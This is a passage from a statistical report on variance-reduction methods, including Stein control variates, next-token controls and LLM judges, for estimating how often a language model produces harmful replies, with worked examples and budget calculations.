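estimate = ĉ + average of [f(x) − ĉ − ψ̂(x)] over the held-out samples

where ψ̂ is the fitted control. If the samples are independent, this estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the judge correction with a fixed β, because the held-out samples played no part in choosing ψ̂.

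The simplified estimator fits the curve to all n samples and uses ĉ as the estimate. This wastes no data, but the estimate can be biased because the fit depends on the same random errors it is meant to correct.

Oates and colleagues compared the simplified and split estimators on a small test problem, estimating the mean of sin(πx) under a standard normal distribution (where π is the number) from 50 samples. The simplified estimator's bias was below about 0.001, while the random error was about 0.01. It also had lower variance than the split estimator, and they recommend it for applications where the estimate need not be exactly unbiased.

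That recommendation comes from a smooth problem with a single variable. South and Sutton warn that the bias is worst when there are many parameters to fit and few samples. In *Regularised Zero-Variance Control Variates for High-Dimensional Variance Reduction*, South, Oates and colleagues (2020) report an example with polynomial controls and only ten samples, where one estimator that reused its samples was noticeably biased and splitting them removed the problem. The same issue arises with judges, so a later section covers how reuse affects estimates in general.

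Oates, Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Convergence Rates for a Class of Estimators Based on Stein's Method*, get an unbiased estimate without setting half the data aside. They fit a separate curve for each sample, using all the others, and average the corrected values. This leave-one-out version generally beat the single split in their simulations, but it takes roughly n times as much computation.

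### How fast the error falls

With plain averaging, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/n. Oates and colleagues proved that the split estimator's mean squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−7/6), up to a constant factor. The fitting error shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/6), where m is the size of the fitting sample, and averaging over the held-out samples gives the other factor of 1/n.

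To reduce the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by a factor of ten, plain averaging needs 100 times as many samples, while a method that converges at exactly the new rate needs about 52 times as many. The method often does much better than this, because the theorem guarantees only a minimum rate under weak assumptions about π.

It does make several assumptions, though:

- The samples are independent draws from π, and π has a continuous derivative.
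- The kernel is smooth and satisfies the boundary condition.
- The Stein kernel is bounded when both arguments are equal. The Gaussian example above breaks this condition, since k₀(x, x) = 1 + x², so Oates and colleagues multiply the kernel by a factor that shrinks far from the origin.
- The penalty λ decreases in proportion to 1/√m.
- The target f is exactly equal to some constant plus some control in the family.

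The last assumption excludes yes-or-no targets, because every function in the family is continuous and an indicator jumps from 0 to 1. The method may still help with an indicator, but this theorem does not guarantee a faster rate.

Experiments suggest that a jump in the function reduces the gain without eliminating it, at least with one variable. *Scalable Control Variates for Monte Carlo Methods via Stochastic Optimization* (Si, Oates and colleagues, 2020) tested kernel controls on six standard functions with 1,000 samples, half of them for fitting. The controls divided the average absolute error by between 65 and 900 for four smooth functions, and by five for a discontinuous one, from 0.020 to 0.004. Achieving that fivefold reduction without controls would take roughly 25 times as many samples. Polynomial controls reduced the error on the discontinuous function only to 0.013.

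Control functionals are best suited to problems with few variables and a smooth target that is expensive to evaluate. Oates and colleagues tested them on one such problem, predicting the forces in a robot arm, where each prediction required an average over two uncertain settings of a statistical model. For the vast majority of the 4,449 test points, control functionals had a lower variance than either plain averaging or quadratic zero-variance controls.

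### The costs of size and dimension

Solving for the weights takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the fitting sample's size. This hardly matters with a few hundred expert labels, since the cube of 500 is 125 million and a laptop can do that many operations in well under a second. It matters a great deal for MCMC, where 100,000 samples are routine and the cube is 10¹⁵.

The number of variables is a more serious limit. In the convergence paper, Oates and colleagues proved a sharper result for bounded regions. Let d be the number of variables, and let r be the smoothness of the density or of the kernel, whichever is lower, measured roughly by the number of available derivatives. The mean squared error then falls approximately as

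n^(−1 − 2r/d)

With r = 2, this is n^(−5) for one variable, n^(−1.4) for ten and n^(−1.04) for a hundred. The advantage over plain averaging almost disappears because a fixed number of samples covers a space more thinly as its dimension grows. If computing time is the main constraint, the method eventually beats plain averaging only when r is larger than d, because its computing time grows with the cube of n.

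The same result determines how to divide the sample between fitting the control and plain averaging. The best share for fitting is 2r/(2r + d), where d is the number of variables. When r = 2, this is 80% for one variable and about 4% for a hundred.

In the accompanying simulations, the benefit disappeared with even fewer variables than these exponents might suggest. The target was a sine wave that depended on only one variable, and the others had no effect on it. With three or four variables in total, control functionals no longer improved on plain averaging at the sample sizes tested. Oates and colleagues had earlier suggested a practical limit of about ten variables. The limit evidently depends on the problem, since a slowly varying target takes far fewer samples to approximate than an oscillating one.

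### Later versions

Researchers have since tried to make Stein controls work with more variables, fewer samples or less computation. South and colleagues returned to polynomials and added penalties to the regression. They tried ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients, and the LASSO, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Either method can fit more coefficients than there are samples. They also tried using only a few variables chosen in advance.

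One of their tests used a model with 61 parameters that distinguishes sonar echoes off metal from echoes off rock. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with plain averaging when estimating the parameters' posterior means.

| Controls | 50 samples | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary regression | not possible | 4.3 | 11 | 13 |
| Linear, LASSO | 1.3 | 4.5 | 10 | 13 |
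| Quadratic, ordinary regression | not possible | not possible | not possible | 45 |
| Quadratic, LASSO | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 40 |
| Linear, five chosen variables | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Control functionals | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 35 |

With 50 samples, nothing helped much, and the best choice was to use only five variables. With 500, simple linear controls beat both the kernel method and the penalised quadratic. Penalties make it feasible to fit larger models, but they don't make up for having too few samples. The gains at 5,000 samples show that control variates can still help when there are many variables. Posterior means are a favourable target because they are averages of a linear function, and linear controls are exact for those when the posterior is normal.

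South, Karvonen and colleagues combine polynomial and kernel controls in one fit, a method called semi-exact control functionals. The polynomial part keeps the estimate exact for low-degree polynomials under a normal distribution, and the kernel part fits the remainder. On a normal test problem with few variables and many samples, the combination was more than 100 times as efficient as plain averaging and up to five times as efficient as the next best method. They also returned to the sonar model with a harder target, the probability that a particular echo came from metal. Control functionals did poorly on it, while the combined method did about as well as polynomials alone. After they counted computing time, even the best methods gave only marginal improvements.

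That paper also offers an approximation that needs less computation because it represents the large kernel table by a subset of its columns. Si and colleagues instead fitted the controls by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which improves the coefficients in many small steps using a few samples at a time. The computation for each pass through the data then grows in proportion to the sample size rather than its cube.

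Their approach also allows φ to be a neural network. In tests on randomly generated smooth functions, polynomial and kernel controls got rapidly worse as the number of variables increased, but neural controls did not. In a model with 500 variables, neural controls performed about as well as a mixture of several kernels and a polynomial below 1,000 samples, but the mixture was better above that. Si and colleagues preferred the mixture in practice because the neural networks needed a lot of manual tuning, which the reported running times don't include.

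*Fast Approximate Solution of Stein Equations for Post-Processing of MCMC* (Liu, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2025) treats the fitting step as a differential equation to solve numerically. It combines an iterative solver, which approaches the answer step by step without inverting the kernel table, with preconditioning, which transforms the equations so that the solver needs fewer steps. This addresses the heavy computation that large MCMC samples require. An evaluator with 500 expert labels doesn't have that problem, and a faster solver doesn't help when the target is yes-or-no rather than smooth, or when the event is rare in the sample.

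## Can Stein control variates be built for language-model text?

Stein control variates can be built for language-model text, but not with the gradient-based operators of the previous section. Text is made of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so it has no density to differentiate. However, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and an evaluator who can read those probabilities can use them to construct quantities with a mean of exactly zero. It is less clear how much variance these quantities would remove from estimates of the harmful-output rate.

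### Why gradients fail on tokens

The Langevin operator uses the derivative of log π, which describes how the density changes when x moves slightly. Text has no such derivative because it is made of discrete tokens and can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Each vocabulary entry has a number, but consecutive numbers don't indicate similar tokens, so entries 4,812 and 4,813 may be unrelated pieces of words.

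Drawing a smooth curve through the probabilities of discrete outcomes does not make Stein's identity hold. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, and join the two log-probabilities with a straight line. Its slope is log 0.1 − log 0.9, or about −2.2. Choosing φ(x) = 1 in Stein's identity then gives ψ(x) = −2.2 for both outcomes, so its mean is −2.2 instead of zero. The identity relies on integration by parts, which requires a probability density along the whole line, but X has all its probability at two points. The same problem arises with the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. A program can compute gradients with respect to these vectors, but sampled text only uses the ones in the vocabulary.

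Published Stein controls of the gradient type therefore use only continuous quantities. *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, and differentiated with respect to the agent's action. *Conditional neural control variates for variance reduction in Bayesian inverse problems* (2026) uses a neural network for φ but still requires a smooth function of continuous unknowns.

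A discrete Stein operator makes the yes-or-no verdict less of an obstacle, because the functions no longer have to be smooth. The remaining difficulty is predicting the verdict from the text.

### Controls from random edits

A discrete Stein operator replaces the derivative with a random edit. Let q be the distribution of the model's replies to a prompt, and choose an editing rule that leaves q unchanged: if x is a random draw from q, the edited text x′ also has distribution q. Any function g then has the same mean before and after the edit, so this control has mean zero:

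ψ(x) = E[g(x′) | x] − g(x)

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators*, compared several operators of this type and recommended two. The Gibbs operator picks one of the d positions at random, erases its token and redraws it from its conditional distribution given all the other tokens. Averaging over these random choices gives

ψ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ Σₐ q(a | x₋ᵢ) g(x with token a at position i) − g(x)

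where x₋ᵢ is the text without its i-th token. The Barker operator compares x with a chosen set of neighbours, such as some of the texts that differ from it in one token:

ψ(x) = Σ [q(y) / (q(x) + q(y))] × (g(y) − g(x)), summed over the neighbours y of x

The control variate has mean zero because the contributions cancel in pairs. When the text is x, which happens with probability q(x), its neighbour y contributes q(x)q(y)/(q(x) + q(y)) × (g(y) − g(x)) to the mean. When the text is y, x contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. This requires only that x is a neighbour of y whenever y is a neighbour of x.

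Shi and colleagues prefer the Gibbs operator when each position has few possible values. When there are many, they prefer the Barker operator, because the computation Gibbs requires grows in proportion to the number of values. Both operators use weights between 0 and 1. Two other operators use unbounded probability ratios, and they made training diverge on one dataset.

### The nearest test of these operators

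Shi and colleagues used discrete Stein operators to estimate gradients. Training a neural network requires the gradient, or slope, of an average with respect to the network's parameters, and an estimate from two or three random samples is very noisy. Their networks were variational autoencoders, which encode an image as hidden variables and then reconstruct it, with 200 binary variables in each layer. They added Gibbs controls to a standard gradient estimator and used a small neural network as the function g.

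They ran 15 tasks on three image datasets, giving the main competing methods the same number of evaluations of the training objective, which takes a lot of compute. With one layer of hidden variables, their method achieved the best training objective on all six tasks using two samples per step, and on five of the six using three. For networks with two to four layers, it was best on seven of nine tasks, though some of the margins were within the variation between runs. Variance was generally lower too. The controls made each training step about 1.5 times as long for a small network, but only 9% longer for a larger one, where the objective itself took most of the time.

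The Gibbs operator needs 400 evaluations of g per sample for 200 binary variables, and would need 50 million for a 500-token reply with a vocabulary of 100,000. Shi and colleagues built g from derivatives of the training objective, but an expert's verdict on a reply has no derivative.

A Gibbs update also requires the probability of a token given the text on both sides, but language models compute it given only the text before the token. To find the two-sided probability, the evaluator has to insert every candidate token and rescore everything that follows.

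A simple example shows a more basic problem. Suppose the first token of the reply to some prompt is "Sure" (compliance) with probability 0.1 and "Sorry" (refusal) otherwise. The rest of the reply is harmful with probability 0.6 after "Sure" and 0.01 after "Sorry".

| First token | Rest is harmful | Rest is harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| Refusal | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
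| Total | 0.069 | 0.931 | 1.000 |

The harmful-output rate for this prompt is 6.9%. Let g be 1 if the first token signals compliance and 0 otherwise, and apply the Gibbs edit to that token alone. If the rest of the reply is harmful, the redrawn token signals compliance with probability 0.060/0.069, or 87%. The same share of harmful replies began with compliance, so the control averages zero among harmful replies. It also averages zero among harmless ones, so it is uncorrelated with harm and removes no variance.

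A Gibbs control from a single position can remove only the variance that comes from redrawing that token while everything else stays fixed. At θ = 5%, if redrawing a token flips the verdict on one reply in a thousand, the control removes at most about 1% of the variance. Combining positions could remove more, and a perfect g would remove all of it, but finding that g requires predicting how harm changes over a long series of single-token edits.

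The Barker operator needs fewer evaluations because the evaluator can choose a handful of neighbouring texts. But replacing a token at random usually produces nonsense. If the edited text is 10,000 times less likely than the original, its weight is about 0.0001. With weights this small, the control variate is almost always close to zero.

### Controls from next-token probabilities

It works better to follow the order in which the model writes. Let s be the prefix (the prompt and the reply so far) and a the token that the model chooses next. For any function g of the two, define

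c = g(s, a) − Σ_b p(b | s) g(s, b)

where p(b | s) is the model's probability of choosing token b after s. The sum is the exact mean of g(s, a) given the prefix, so c has mean zero after every prefix and therefore overall. An evaluator can also add up such controls over all positions in the reply, and the total still has mean zero.

Apart from a change of sign, this control is the Gibbs control for the last token of a text that ends at that point. Because that text has no later tokens, the conditional probability used in the Gibbs control is the next-token probability. The control also keeps the token's influence on everything that follows in the full reply, whereas the full-text Gibbs edit removes that influence by holding the rest of the reply fixed.

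In the example, let g be the compliance indicator again. The control is now 0.9 if the reply begins with compliance and −0.1 if it does not. The calculation is the same as for a judge:

- The variance of the harm label is 0.069 × 0.931 = 0.0642.
- The variance of the control is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- The covariance is 0.060 − 0.1 × 0.069 = 0.0531.
- The best coefficient is 0.0531/0.09 = 0.59, the difference between the two harm probabilities.
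- The share of variance removed is 0.0531²/(0.09 × 0.0642), or about 49%.

With 500 labelled replies to this prompt, the control lowers the standard error from 1.13 to 0.81 percentage points. Matching that without the control would take about 976 labels. Suppose 60 of the 500 replies begin with compliance instead of the expected 50, and experts find 41 harmful replies, or 8.2%. Compliant openings are then 2 points above their expected rate, so the evaluator subtracts 0.59 × 2 = 1.18 points, which gives an estimate of 7.0%. The evaluator can compute the control's mean from the model's own probabilities, so this method needs no judge or scored pool.

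The remaining 51% of the variance arises after the first token. The ideal g(s, a), which would remove this variance too, is the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, given everything up to and including token a. Each control is then the amount by which one token raised or lowered that probability. Over a whole reply, these changes add up to Y − h(x), the final verdict minus the prompt's own probability of harm. Subtracting them from Y leaves h(x) for every reply, so no variance remains. An evaluator who knew this g exactly would already know h(x), so in practice g is an approximation.

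An evaluator who can also force the first token can do better by labelling compliant and refusing replies separately, then weighting the two harm rates by 0.1 and 0.9. Neyman's allocation rule gives about 177 of the 500 labels to compliant replies instead of about 50. This removes 70% of the variance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by repeatedly moving the sampling effort towards prefixes that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

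### The same idea in reinforcement learning and poker

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the expected final outcome from it, and the advantage of an action is how much the action changes that expectation. The ideal next-token control is therefore an advantage, where the prefix is the situation and the token is the action.

Reinforcement learning also uses control variates, called baselines, to estimate a training gradient rather than a mean. The usual estimate multiplies each outcome by the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. That derivative has mean zero, so subtracting a baseline from the outcome before multiplying doesn't change the average gradient, as long as the baseline depends only on the situation. Liu, Feng and colleagues used Stein's identity to allow baselines that also depend on the action.

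Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance more than ordinary baselines on standard benchmarks. They traced the improvements reported earlier to details of the published code that introduced bias. Much of the variance came from events after the action, and inaccurate value estimates mattered more than the choice of baseline. They did expect action-dependent baselines to help when a single action can decide the outcome, such as stepping off a cliff. The opening words of a reply to a harmful request may have a similar effect. Tucker and colleagues also note that the average over actions is easy to compute exactly when the set of actions is small and discrete.

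Poker is a closer parallel, because the goal is also to estimate a mean. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) estimates how much a poker program wins per hand. Luck makes this hard to measure. The result of an earlier 80,000-hand match between a program and professionals was only on the edge of statistical significance. For each card dealt and each action by a player with a known strategy, AIVAT compares the estimated value after that card or action with the average over all the possible ones. It also averages over the private cards that the player could have held.

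In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, so the same precision required about a tenth as many hands. Its value estimates came from a drastically simplified version of the game, which is encouraging for evaluators who can only predict harm roughly. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) still describes AIVAT as the state of the art for this purpose.

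### Published tests on text

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use a Stein control variate to estimate a harmful-output rate. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) lists separate sections on discrete operators and gradient estimation, but none on evaluating language models.

The next-token control has been published under a different name. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) derive it from reward shaping, a reinforcement-learning technique that spreads a final reward over earlier steps. They call g a potential and prove that the estimator is unbiased. They mention the probability of harmful output as a motivation, but their experiments measure other things.

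Two of those experiments have yes-or-no targets. One estimated how often a detector recognises watermarked text. The watermark makes the model favour a changing list of "green" tokens, and the detector counts them. Re and colleagues generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts in every setting. Their g was a simple formula for the chance of reaching the detection threshold, given the number of green tokens so far. The median reduction in variance was 36% overall and 44% when the detection probability was between 0.1% and 50%. A control that used only the final token removed less than 3% of the variance.

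The other experiment estimated the probability that a 100-token story falls in a given readability band. No simple formula was available, so the experiment used predictors trained on the number of characters, words and sentences so far. This reduced variance by a median of 12% compared with a method that already sampled unusual texts more often. Getting the same reduction from sampling alone would take about 900,000 more stories than the 6.68 million used.

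The gains were far larger for counting exact phrases. Among phrases whose gain could be measured reliably enough, the median phrase needed 1.2% of the computation that plain sampling would take to estimate its frequency equally well. The model's own probabilities show how likely it is to complete a phrase, even if the phrase never appears in the sample. This could help when the harm is a fixed string, such as a forbidden command, but experts usually judge harm by meaning.

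A harm predictor may have few examples to learn from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training a model to predict a rare event is itself a rare-event problem. With 500 labels and a true rate of 5%, the evaluator has about 25 harmful replies to learn from. The evaluator could instead train the predictor on thousands of scores from an automated judge. A biased judge would make the control less effective, but the control's mean would still be zero.

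A poor g can increase the variance if the evaluator subtracts the full correction. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) introduced a special case of the method to measure how much two models differ, and stated a theorem that it never has higher variance than plain sampling. Re and colleagues give a counterexample in which the contributions of two tokens cancel, but averaging over each token separately removes the cancellation. In their tests of this measure, plain sampling was better for 1.5% of prompts. The evaluator can remedy this by scaling the correction by an estimated coefficient, as with a judge.

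### What the evaluator needs

The method requires next-token probabilities, so it does not work through an interface that returns only text. An interface that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens is enough if g takes a single value for all other tokens. The combined probability of those other tokens is one minus the sum of the 20 probabilities, and the control's mean is still exactly zero.

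Using a compliance indicator also avoids most of the computation, because it needs only the total probability of the compliant tokens. A neural predictor of harm would have to score all 100,000 possible next tokens at each position, though grouping the unlikely ones reduces that to 21 candidates. The evaluator can also limit the controls to the first few positions, which may determine whether the model complies.

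The probabilities must be the ones the sampler used. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. In the example, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.7 lowers the probability of compliance from 10% to about 4.2%. If the rest of the reply behaves as before, the true harmful-output rate is now 3.5%. An evaluator who still centred the control at 10% would get 6.9% on average, about twice the true rate, and having experts label more replies would not correct the error.

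Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which probably makes the answer's first token less useful. If the reasoning already leads to a refusal, the probability of compliance and the control variate are both close to zero. Most of the random variation is then in the reasoning, where it is harder to tell which tokens matter. Developers may also hide the reasoning from outside evaluators.

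Long agent runs add another source of chance, because an agent's prefix includes search results, program output and messages from other people, none of which are sampled from the model's probabilities. Controls on the model's own tokens still have mean zero, because each is conditioned on everything before it, but they cannot correct for chance in the search results. AIVAT has the same limitation when the opponent's strategy is unknown.

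### Variation between prompts remains

Next-token controls have mean zero for each prompt, so they cannot be used to tell whether the evaluator happened to draw unusually dangerous prompts. In the variance formula from the first section, they reduce only the part that comes from sampling replies.

Suppose that 10% of prompts have a 50% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the rest never do. The overall rate is 5%. With one reply per prompt, the variance of a label is 0.0475, of which 0.0225 comes from differences between prompts and 0.025 from differences between replies to the same prompt. A perfect next-token control would remove 53% of the total, and one that halved the within-prompt variance would remove 26%. If ten replies per prompt were averaged, even a perfect control would remove only 10% of the remaining variance.

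If every harmful prompt produced harm every time, these controls would have no effect, but a judge could still help because its average score differs between safe and harmful prompts.

The controls are more useful when the prompts are fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) is about the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt, so all the variance comes from the reply. A test that ends after one token is simpler still, because it can be scored directly from the next-token probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this method, which removes all the variance within prompts. If the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it cuts the total variance by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per prompt.

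## Is the judge's mean known, and what does it cost to estimate?

Any error in a control variate's mean passes into the estimate, multiplied by β. The next-token controls in the previous section avoid this problem because their mean is exactly zero. A judge's mean score p is usually computed from a pool of scored outputs, and whether it counts as known depends on the population the evaluator wants to describe.

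### Which population the estimate describes

The mean of a next-token control is known exactly for each prompt, so the final estimate applies to new replies to the tested prompts. It also applies to a wider population of prompts if the tested ones are a random sample from it.

If a claim concerns only a fixed list that the judge has scored in full, the judge's mean is exact, as in survey sampling. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives several cases where the list itself is the proper target: reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed corpus. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat benchmarks this way in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. Their confidence intervals are for accuracy on the benchmark suite and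 do not directly cover similar questions outside it.

If the list represents a larger population, Mozer explains that survey statisticians call this a two-phase design, in which a large first sample gets cheap measurements and a smaller sample drawn from it gets expensive ones. Mozer also points out that the pool in machine-learning studies is often a convenience sample or a stream that changes over time. Random labelling within such a pool gives an accurate answer about whatever population the pool represents, which may not be the one the evaluator meant to study.

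Benchmarks with random replies fall in between. Scoring one reply to each of 1,000 prompts makes p exact for those replies, but the model would reply differently next time, so p is still an estimate of the average over all the replies it could give to those prompts. The choice of target can change a conclusion. When NIST tested 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

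### The variance from a finite pool

Suppose the evaluator draws the n labelled outputs at random from a scored pool of N, and uses the pool's mean score in place of p. Let Ȳ_N be the share of the pool that experts would call harmful if they labelled all of it. Nobody observes this number, but it splits the error into two parts:

estimate − θ = (estimate − Ȳ_N) + (Ȳ_N − θ)

The left-hand part arises because the experts label only some of the pool, and the right-hand part because the pool is itself a sample. For any given pool, the left-hand part averages zero over the random choice of which outputs to label. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add. With the best coefficient β\*,

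variance = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) (1/n − 1/N) + Var(Y)/N

and collecting terms gives

variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

The judge's scores explain a share ρ² of the variance in the labels, and the evaluator can reduce the sampling error from that share by scoring more pool outputs instead of collecting more expert labels. The table applies the formula to the running example, with 500 labels, a true rate of 5% and ρ² = 0.335.

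| Scored pool (N) | Standard error (points) | Share of variance from the N term | Equivalent number of labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.97 | 33% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 20% | 601 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 11% | 668 |
| 5,000 | 0.81 | 4.8% | 715 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | 1.2% | 742 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0 | 752 |

A pool of 500 doesn't help, because it is the labelled sample itself. With a pool of 20,000, the estimate is almost as good as with an exact p.

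If the target is only the pool, the term Var(Y)/N disappears from the formula as it stood before terms were combined. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error is 0.56 points for the harmful share of those outputs and 0.89 for the population they came from. For fresh replies to the same 1,000 prompts, it ranges from 0.56, if each prompt always or never produces harm, to 0.89, if every prompt has the same 5% chance of harm. With 20,000 outputs, the choice of target hardly matters because the standard error ranges only from 0.79 to 0.80 points.

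Sometimes the evaluator has an old labelled sample and scores a separate pool of N new outputs from the same population. The errors in the two mean scores are then independent, and the best coefficient shrinks to

β = β\* × N/(N + n)

In the example, β falls from 0.446 to 0.435 with 20,000 new outputs and to 0.297 with 1,000. The evaluator can get exactly the same estimate without this adjustment by adding the labelled outputs' scores to the pool and using β\* with the combined mean.

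### Dividing the budget

Engineers have the same problem when they combine a slow, accurate simulation with a fast, rough one whose mean is unknown. *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) calls the method approximate control variates because it estimates that mean from extra runs of the fast simulation. Engineers have also worked out how to divide a budget between the two simulations.

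Let c_Y be the cost of an expert's verdict and c_F the cost of adding one scored output to the pool. An extra dollar spent on labels lowers the variance in proportion to (1 − ρ²)/(n²c_Y), and an extra dollar spent on the pool lowers it in proportion to ρ²/(N²c_F). At the best split these are equal, so

N/n = √(ρ² c_Y / ((1 − ρ²) c_F))

If a label costs 1,000 times as much as a scored output, the best ratio of scored outputs to labels in the example is about 22, or roughly 11,200 scored outputs for 500 labels. At $5 per label and half a cent per scored output, the labels cost $2,500 and the scored outputs $56. Any ratio from 5 to 100 keeps the cost of a given precision within 6% of the minimum.

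The next table compares the running judge with the stricter one from the earlier table, which raised a fifth as many false flags and had ρ² = 0.63. The savings are relative to buying labels alone for the same precision, and they ignore the cost of generating the outputs.

| Label cost ÷ scored-output cost | Running judge: best N/n | Saving | Stricter judge: best N/n | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
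| 10,000 | 71 | 33% | 131 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 22 | 30% | 41 | 60% |
| 100 | 7 | 24% | 13 | 53% |
| 10 | 2 | under 1% | 4 | 26% |

The judge in the running example is worth its cost only when a label costs at least about ten times as much as a scored output. A better judge is still worth using when that ratio is much lower.

At the best split, each source's share of the budget equals its share of the variance, so a finished study is easy to check. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used GPT-5 as the trusted source, at 16 times the cost of its judge. With 5% of outputs labelled, uncertainty from calibrating the judge made up about 90% of the variance, but labels made up only about 44% of the spending. The study had too few labels for its budget, and the square-root rule suggests labelling about 17% of outputs.

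Fixing the coefficient at 1 changes how the budget should be split. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for that case, in which a judge is worth using only if its mean squared error is at least slightly below the variance of the labels. The judge in the running example has an error of 0.0575 against a variance of 0.0475, so under this rule the whole budget would go to experts. If the evaluator first calibrates the judge by replacing each flag with 0.457 and each pass with 0.011, the shares of those outputs that are actually harmful, the judge meets the condition and the rule gives the same ratio of 22.

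They tested their methods on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots. To estimate one model's win rate over another with a typical error of five points, their best method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. This method also chose which items received an expensive rating. Those ratings came from repeated calls to a language model, so the result does not show that the method saves human labour.

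### What a scored output really costs

The cost c_F includes generating the output as well as judging it. Both cost very little for short chat replies, and generation is free for replies already in a company's logs. But suppose an agent run costs $2 to generate and an expert charges $60 to read the transcript, while the judge's fee is negligible. The best ratio then drops to about 4, and the judge cuts the total cost of reaching a given precision by 18%. The maximum saving, if scored outputs were free, would be about a third.

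Calling the judge several times per output can save money when labels are expensive. Suppose a fifth of the variance in the judge's scores arises because its verdict on the same output varies between calls. Averaging three calls then raises ρ² from 0.335 to 0.386. Even if this triples c_F, the saving rises from 30% to 33% at the original cost ratio of 1,000. The evaluator must average three calls in both the labelled sample and the pool, and the extra calls don't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

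Buying scores also leaves less money for human labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises evaluators to deduct the cost of new scores before setting the human-label budget, and to count any labels bought for validation.

When several judges are available at different prices, the evaluator can use a cheap judge to estimate the mean of an expensive one. Experts label n outputs, the expensive judge scores N, and the cheap judge scores a still larger pool of M, with each sample drawn from the next larger one. If the judges' squared correlations with the reference labels are ρ₁² and ρ₂², and the expensive judge's is higher, the variance is

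Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ₁²)/n + (ρ₁² − ρ₂²)/N + ρ₂²/M]

For example, suppose an evaluator has 500 labels and runs the stricter judge on 1,000 outputs and the cheap judge on 50,000. The standard error is 0.70 points, compared with 0.81 without the cheap judge. If the evaluator ran the stricter judge on 5,000 outputs instead, adding the cheap judge would lower the standard error only from 0.64 to 0.62 points.

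In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a method that automatically chooses among such arrangements. On Chatbot Arena, with 250 human labels, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best single judge on small budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was never the best choice, because it cost more and its scores correlated no better with human preferences. In a test on mathematical proofs, they let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for 125 to 500 words before judging. Longer reasoning raised the correlation but did not generally reduce the bias. On large budgets, their method used medium-length reasoning to estimate the mean score that longer reasoning would give.

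### Adding Stein controls to a judge

A judge and a Stein control can work together, because for any β

E[Y] = E[Y − βF] + βE[F]

Experts' labels estimate the first term. The second is β times the judge's own flag rate, so the evaluator can estimate it without any experts, and next-token controls can make that estimate more precise. If the controls remove a share R² of the variance in the judge's scores, and are uncorrelated with Y − βF, the total variance becomes

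Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + (1 − R²)ρ²/N]

If the evaluator trains these controls on judge scores, copying the judge's mistakes does no harm here because the target is the judge's verdict.

But the gain is usually small. Controls that remove half the variance in the judge's scores have the same effect as doubling the pool of scored outputs. With 20,000 outputs, that is equivalent to adding fewer than five expert labels. With 1,000, it is equivalent to adding 67, but doubling the pool would cost just $5 at half a cent per output. Combining the controls with the judge is worthwhile when new outputs are expensive, the pool is small and the judge is good enough for the N term to matter. Next-token controls cannot remove variation between prompts, so R² may be well below the one half assumed here.

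The same controls can remove more variance if the evaluator also applies them to the labelled sample. In the previous section's one-prompt example, the control based on the first token removed 49% of the variance. A judge with the usual error rates and an exactly known mean would remove 40%. Using both in one regression removes 62%, if the judge's errors are independent of the first token given the true label. With 500 labels, using both reduces the standard error from 1.13 points to 0.70.

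The nearest existing theory comes from numerical simulation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel Control Functional*, start with a series of increasingly accurate and expensive approximations f₀, f₁, …, f_L, and write the target mean as

E[f_L] = E[f₀] + E[f₁ − f₀] + … + E[f_L − f_(L−1)]

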